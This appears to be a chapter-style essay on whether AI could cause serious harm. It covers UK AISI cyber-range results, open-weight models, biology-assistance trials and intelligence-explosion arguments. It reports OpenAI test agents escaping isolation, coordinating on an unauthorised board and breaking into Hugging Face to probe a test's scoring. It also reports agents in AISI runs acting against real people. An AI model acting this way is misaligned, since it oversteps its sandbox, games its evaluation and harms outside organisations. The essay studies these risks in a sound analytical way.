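The Last Ones was also easier because its designers had put weaknesses in it for an attacker to find. For its next test, Zero Energy, AISI tried to build a company network without any. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover its own way through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

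Two models succeeded, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best at running a shop in the Vending-Bench Arena, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took a little over five hours. It could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

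Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building their own tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. A model that had only memorised old attacks would have had much more trouble. The results fit GPT-6 Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it also had to work out how an unfamiliar system behaved. But the test gave the models no employees to befriend or deceive, so it required almost nothing but technical reasoning.

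The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. The network was small and didn't use the online services that most companies now rely on.

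Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

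There is some evidence that human defenders would make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. On individual exercises in attacking networks, Astra, the newer model, succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 94%. On exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 85%. But on evasion, or avoiding detection, their success rates were nearly the same, at 52% and 51%. Evasion is probably the part of an attack most like dealing with people, because the attacker has to guess what a suspicious defender will notice. Irregular also found that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of networks.

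### Many cheap attempts

However, an attacker that can try many targets only has to find the ones with weak defenses. Suppose a criminal spends $168 on an attack against each of 1,000 companies, and 2% of the attacks work. The criminal has broken into 20 companies for $168,000, or $8,400 each. Attacks on real networks would probably cost more, and companies warn one another, but a human expert who needed 20 hours for each attempt would take about ten years of full-time work to get through 1,000 companies.

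The NCSC is worried about this scale. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI makes it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses in enormous numbers, though it hasn't invented new ways to attack. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports the agency's forecast, which covers the systems that supply electricity and food. The agency's job is to get companies to improve their defences, so it has a reason to sound urgent, but it also sees more real attacks than most organisations do.

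Epoch AI reports, however, that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests but launched without a catastrophe following. Their point is fair, because if the ability to attack networks were enough to cause a catastrophe, one should have happened by now.

One reason nothing did may be that OpenAI and Anthropic control who can use their strongest models and for what. They can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. One of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. At advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2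 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027. If they arrive and serious attacks remain rare, the sceptics will have a much stronger case, because the companies' safeguards will no longer explain why attacks are rare.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

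METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published its own investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the cyber security consulting firm Booz Allen, adds that the attackers found previously unknown weaknesses, left the test environment and got into another organisation's working systems. OpenAI says that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, was not involved.

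METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They apparently weren't trying to harm Hugging Face or gain power over anyone, so the attack could have happened even if LeCun is right that machines have no drive to dominate.

A sensible person would have seen that the agents' developer didn't want them to attack another company, whatever they hoped to learn about the test. The agents' judgement was terrible, but it didn't stop them from getting in. Claudius's poor judgement cost it money because its customers could take advantage of it, whereas the Hugging Face agents did most of their damage before anyone knew whom to blame.

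Getting 700 people to commit a crime together would take money, threats or a persuasive leader. The agents in this incident managed with a message board, which supports the view that AI systems can organise themselves more easily than people can. About 500 agents didn't join, though. The attack also may not have needed 700 agents, since single agents have completed AISI's simulated attacks.

The break-in led OpenAI to pause some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and to keep its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September Axios reported that the US senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in. The agents hadn't needed Hugging Face's trust, but they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so people could still stop them once they knew what was happening.

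This wasn't the only time agents went beyond a test. AISI ran the exercise that led to the attempt on the maintainer 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The behaviour was uncommon and came mostly from one model, but a company that runs many thousands of agents should expect to see uncommon behaviour fairly often.

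In other attacks, people chose the targets. Booz Allen's examples include a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and attacks in August 2026 on several government organisations in an Asian country, reportedly by Chinese groups. Engadget also mentions an AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the department's online services were down for days, though it isn't clear how much the attack relied on AI. In such cases the AI doesn't need a goal of its own, because it has a human partner of the kind Wei Dai described, who supplies whatever abilities it lacks.

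### Harm that needs hands

A network attack suits AI because it happens entirely inside computers. Other dangerous work is physical and requires practical skill as well as knowledge. AISI reports that the leading models now far outperform people with PhDs on its written biology questions, but that knowledge alone isn't enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

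These percentages represent only about four and five people. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. With numbers this small, AI help could have more than doubled a beginner's chance of finishing or cut it by more than half. More people succeeded at the individual tasks, and the group with AI help did better on four of the five. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times.

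So the trial shows that in mid-2025 a beginner with a chatbot was still very unlikely to complete the whole sequence, not that AI is useless in a laboratory. Part of the reason is familiar from baking bread. A recipe says to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but a beginner doesn't know how elastic it should feel. Franklin's crew had the same problem in the Arctic, despite their books.

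The models in the trial are also old now. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Nobody knows whether help with laboratory work has improved nearly as fast. A newer model might be better at explaining what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph, but it still couldn't give a beginner steady hands. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

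### What different kinds of harm require

The table compares four ways an AI system might do harm. The entries are rough judgements based on the cases so far, and they assume the system has no robot body.

| Route to harm | Social competence | Physical skill | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Little, though tricking staff can help | None | Little, beyond a supply of computers |
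| Laboratory work | Little, if a willing person is already involved | High | High, because someone has to do the work |
| Fraud | Some, though many attempts can make up for a lack of it | Little or none | Victims have to hand over money or passwords |
| Political control | High, unless an ally supplies it | Little | Very high, from many people for a long time |

Fraud is in between because the criminal has to convince someone, but only briefly. A clumsy message that fools one person in 10,000 will still fool 100 if it reaches a million people. The persuasion trials suggest that AI models could write much better messages, although people who expect a trick are harder to convince than paid volunteers.

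Political control is different because it has to last. An attack that cut off a city's electricity for a week could kill people in hospitals and cost businesses a lot of money. But engineers would be working to restore the power, and the attacker wouldn't be running the city in the meantime. The NCSC advises keeping tested backups and rehearsing recovery because some attacks will succeed, and these measures help make the damage temporary. Nothing in AISI's simulations or the Hugging Face break-in comes close to lasting control of a society. They also don't show that AI could destroy humanity quickly, which wouldn't require controlling anyone.

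An attacker could try to turn damage into control by threatening to do it again. Ransomware gangs already do this on a small scale when they lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Victims pay only if they believe the gang will unlock the files in return. An AI that tried to rule a whole country by threats would have the same problem, because people have little reason to obey if they expect the power to go off anyway.

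## AI that does AI research: whether one ability can produce the others

An AI that can black out a city but can't win anyone's loyalty might still gain lasting control if it is good enough at AI research to build a successor that is good at politics. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion therefore worry even about a capable reasoner without social competence, and think it matters little which other abilities a machine starts with.

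Good's 1965 argument describes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but it relies on only one of these, the design of machines. A machine that was superhuman at design and hopeless with people could start the same process of machines designing better machines. Good didn't ask whether the resulting machines would be any better with people.

### Chalmers's link between abilities

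In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers first sets out Good's argument in terms of intelligence as a whole. In that form, the argument needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers then restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, using two abilities he labels G and H (his G is not the statistical factor g). G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming ability might be an example. H is an ability that people fear or care about for its own sake, such as the ability to wage war or make peace. An explosion in G will lead to one in H only if the two are correlated, and Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question".

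The link he needs between G and H is fairly weak. For any level of H, there has to be some level of G high enough to produce it, but that level of G can be enormous. The designer doesn't need to have H itself, as long as better designers are better at building systems that have it. For example, a machine with no political skill could become steadily better at building machines that have it.

Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to fail because those who could build more capable AI don't build it. People may decide not to. An AI may also decline to build a successor, because its designers trained it to decline or because a successor with other aims would be a rival. If it does build one, the danger to people is much the same whether the original machine or its successor has the political skill.

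Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom argues that a system with intelligence amplification could use it to acquire any of the others it lacked. He thinks a system could also start from a different superpower. A brilliant strategist, for example, might devise a plan that eventually makes it more intelligent. By the same reasoning, a brilliant manipulator might persuade engineers to improve it.

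Some of these superpowers need more than a better mind. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a critique of Bostrom's book, distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Technology research requires laboratories, and economic productivity requires factories and customers. A system that redesigned its own mind would still have to acquire them.

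### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Whether G explodes depends on how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved abilities to improve AI. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Yudkowsky introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one.

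Suppose AI researchers make one unit of improvement to a model and then use the better model to look for more. If each unit yields 0.8 of a further unit, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 units. If each unit yields 1.2 further units, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and they keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips or a decision by the people in charge.

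The speed of this process depends on how long each round takes as well as on the multiplier. In Fermi's reactor the multiplier was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because it relied on a small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplier, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Twenty rounds of AI improvement would take ten years at six months a round, but less than five months at a week a round.

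Yudkowsky gives arguments for multipliers below, near and far above one. The argument for a low multiplier is that good ideas run out quickly, so millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. The argument for a high multiplier is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is greatly oversimplified. It also concerns brains that natural selection improved, whereas the question about AI is how much a mind gains by improving itself.

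Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, which would leave the last machine only about 21% better than the first human designer. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, for example, while an average person would have produced nothing like it. But Turing also had training that the average person lacks, so the example doesn't separate the effect of his ability from that of his expertise.

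### What social competence gains

Now suppose each unit of research ability brings only a tenth of a unit of social competence. The table shows the total gains after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Research gain at 0.8 | Social gain at 0.8 | Research gain at 1.2 | Social gain at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 187 | 19 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1,182 | 118 |

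If the growth continues, even this weak link will eventually give an awkward system a great deal of social competence, but otherwise the system will stay awkward.

The result also depends on the link between research ability and social competence staying equally strong. Suppose the first unit of research ability adds a tenth of a unit of social competence, and each later unit adds half as much as the one before. The system will then never gain more than a fifth of a unit of social competence, however good it becomes at research. Chalmers's condition fails here because no level of G is high enough to bring a high level of H.

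The persuasion trials suggest an answer in between. Each tenfold increase in computing made models more persuasive by a similar number of points. A research system whose abilities grew exponentially could keep supplying such increases, and its persuasiveness would rise steadily rather than exponentially. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, or whether it applies to leadership or lasting trust.

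### Chollet's case against an explosion

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because its intelligence depends on its body, its upbringing and the culture around it. He wrote that a smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Similarly, he argued, a superhuman brain in today's world would not achieve much more than a smart person does, because its surroundings would limit it.

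Chollet's evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have an exceptional impact. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he says there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is likely to achieve more in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. But in the study of precocious children, the highest scorers went on to achieve the most. The computer scientist Aaronson objected to Chollet's claim by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three changed science enormously, but none of them ruled a country, so they are better evidence that intelligence brings impact than that it brings power.

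Yudkowsky replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point is that people's brains are too similar for differences between people to show what intelligence can do. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and even Einstein can't have had a complex mental ability that other people lack altogether. Yudkowsky suggests that, by Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that humans can't reach the Moon.

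He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it played far better than any human, although no person could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters. This is strong evidence that the best human performance isn't a natural limit. It is much weaker evidence against Chollet's claim about surroundings, because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one.

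Chollet also argued that civilisation already improves itself, at a roughly linear pace, because each improvement runs into new bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially. He accepts that science has progressed more or less linearly in recent decades but blames this on bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to find inside a single AI. He guesses that AI might progress fifty times faster if researchers could think a thousand times faster, even though they would often have to wait for experiments. Chollet's claim that human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI would hold only if thinking that much faster would barely speed up progress.

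### Hanson's thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one system could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to make better tools in secret until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance.

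The nearest real example Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

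Yudkowsky thinks the difference is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to it. Engelbart's mouse may have saved his engineers some time, but the same people still had to think of the next invention. An improvement in AI can improve whatever is doing the thinking. Yudkowsky also doubts that large communities are as productive as their size suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people on the internet, who had four strong young players advising them. But a chess team can play only one move at a time, so most of its members' ideas go unused, while a thousand engineers can each improve a different part of a program.

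The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, somewhat supports Hanson. According to The Decoder, people made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The average gain was about 4.4% a step, and no single step accounted for most of the progress. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took around 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. When METR let six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions.

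Thousands of AI agents could in principle form their own community and supply the small insights. They would still lack the users Hanson mentions, who notice that a tool is awkward when they try to do their jobs with it. A computer can time a training program, but only people can report that a chatbot is irritating, so the lack of users matters more for improving social competence than for making the program faster.

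If Hanson is right, AI might still become socially competent, but gradually and through many companies selling that ability. People and other AI systems would then have time to respond, and no single system would be far ahead of the rest.

### Skills that need data from people

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a similar worry mathematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They separate the "narrow" capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the "broad" ones useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could keep accelerating while broad ones did not, for example because the data needed for broad ones ran short. They expect the fastest progress in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

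Social skill is hard to test without people. A computer can test a new piece of code in seconds, but testing whether a message calms an angry customer requires a customer to read it. The model that picked convincing replies in the persuasion trials, for example, had to learn from conversations with real people. Better research ability can't entirely replace such data.

A shortage of data may be only a small obstacle to getting better at brief conversations, but it would be a much larger obstacle to learning how to build lasting trust. Suppose a company wants to compare 1,000 ways of calming angry customers and tries each on 100 people. It needs 100,000 conversations, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could probably have in a day. But if the company wants to know which approach makes customers trust it two years later, it has to wait two years, however clever its researchers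 are.

A research system might overcome some of this by inventing ways to learn from less data. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system trying to do better on benchmarks might discover methods that let models learn quickly while in use. People learn to get on with others from fairly few acquaintances, so learning from few examples is possible, although evolution gave them a head start. The system could also practise on simulated people, but Hanania's doubts about simulated countries would apply to them too.

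### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models as raters. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code its engineers merged per day had risen about eightfold since 2024, though more code doesn't always mean more progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

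Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both results could be true. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, which would make research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, and the work it doesn't do yet may be the hardest to automate.

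OpenAI's researchers also depend on AI more and more. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, or at least that OpenAI is willing to pay for them, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

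In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do the hardest part of the work. They gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

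Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on their own answer may be hard to please. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July. But the result agrees with what other researchers have noticed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and say many people have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

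### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They measure a model's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7 on this index.

Suppose one extra point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. Past evidence suggests that algorithms will then eventually become about 15% more efficient, meaning they need less computing to reach the same level of ability. That gain adds roughly one more point to the index. Each point therefore leads to another, so 15% is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

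They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%, based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive after the index had risen by 16 points. A gain of 9% a point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of about four. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another. Progress below the threshold doesn't have to stop in this model, unlike in the series that stops at 5 units, but it keeps slowing down unless companies add more people or computers.

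The 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the study's nine economists call its estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

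Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces that process's computing to almost nothing, the whole job still needs about half as much computing as before, so efficiency has only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", because progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. A spurt might end before it had produced much social competence, or after it had produced a very capable AI researcher.

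The loop also depends on other people's cooperation, but the AI needs little charm to get it. A company will usually supply computers to a system that is good at AI research, because the company profits from better models. It may even have the missing social skills developed, since customers will pay for a model that handles people well. People who live near a data centre have less to gain, and some oppose construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.
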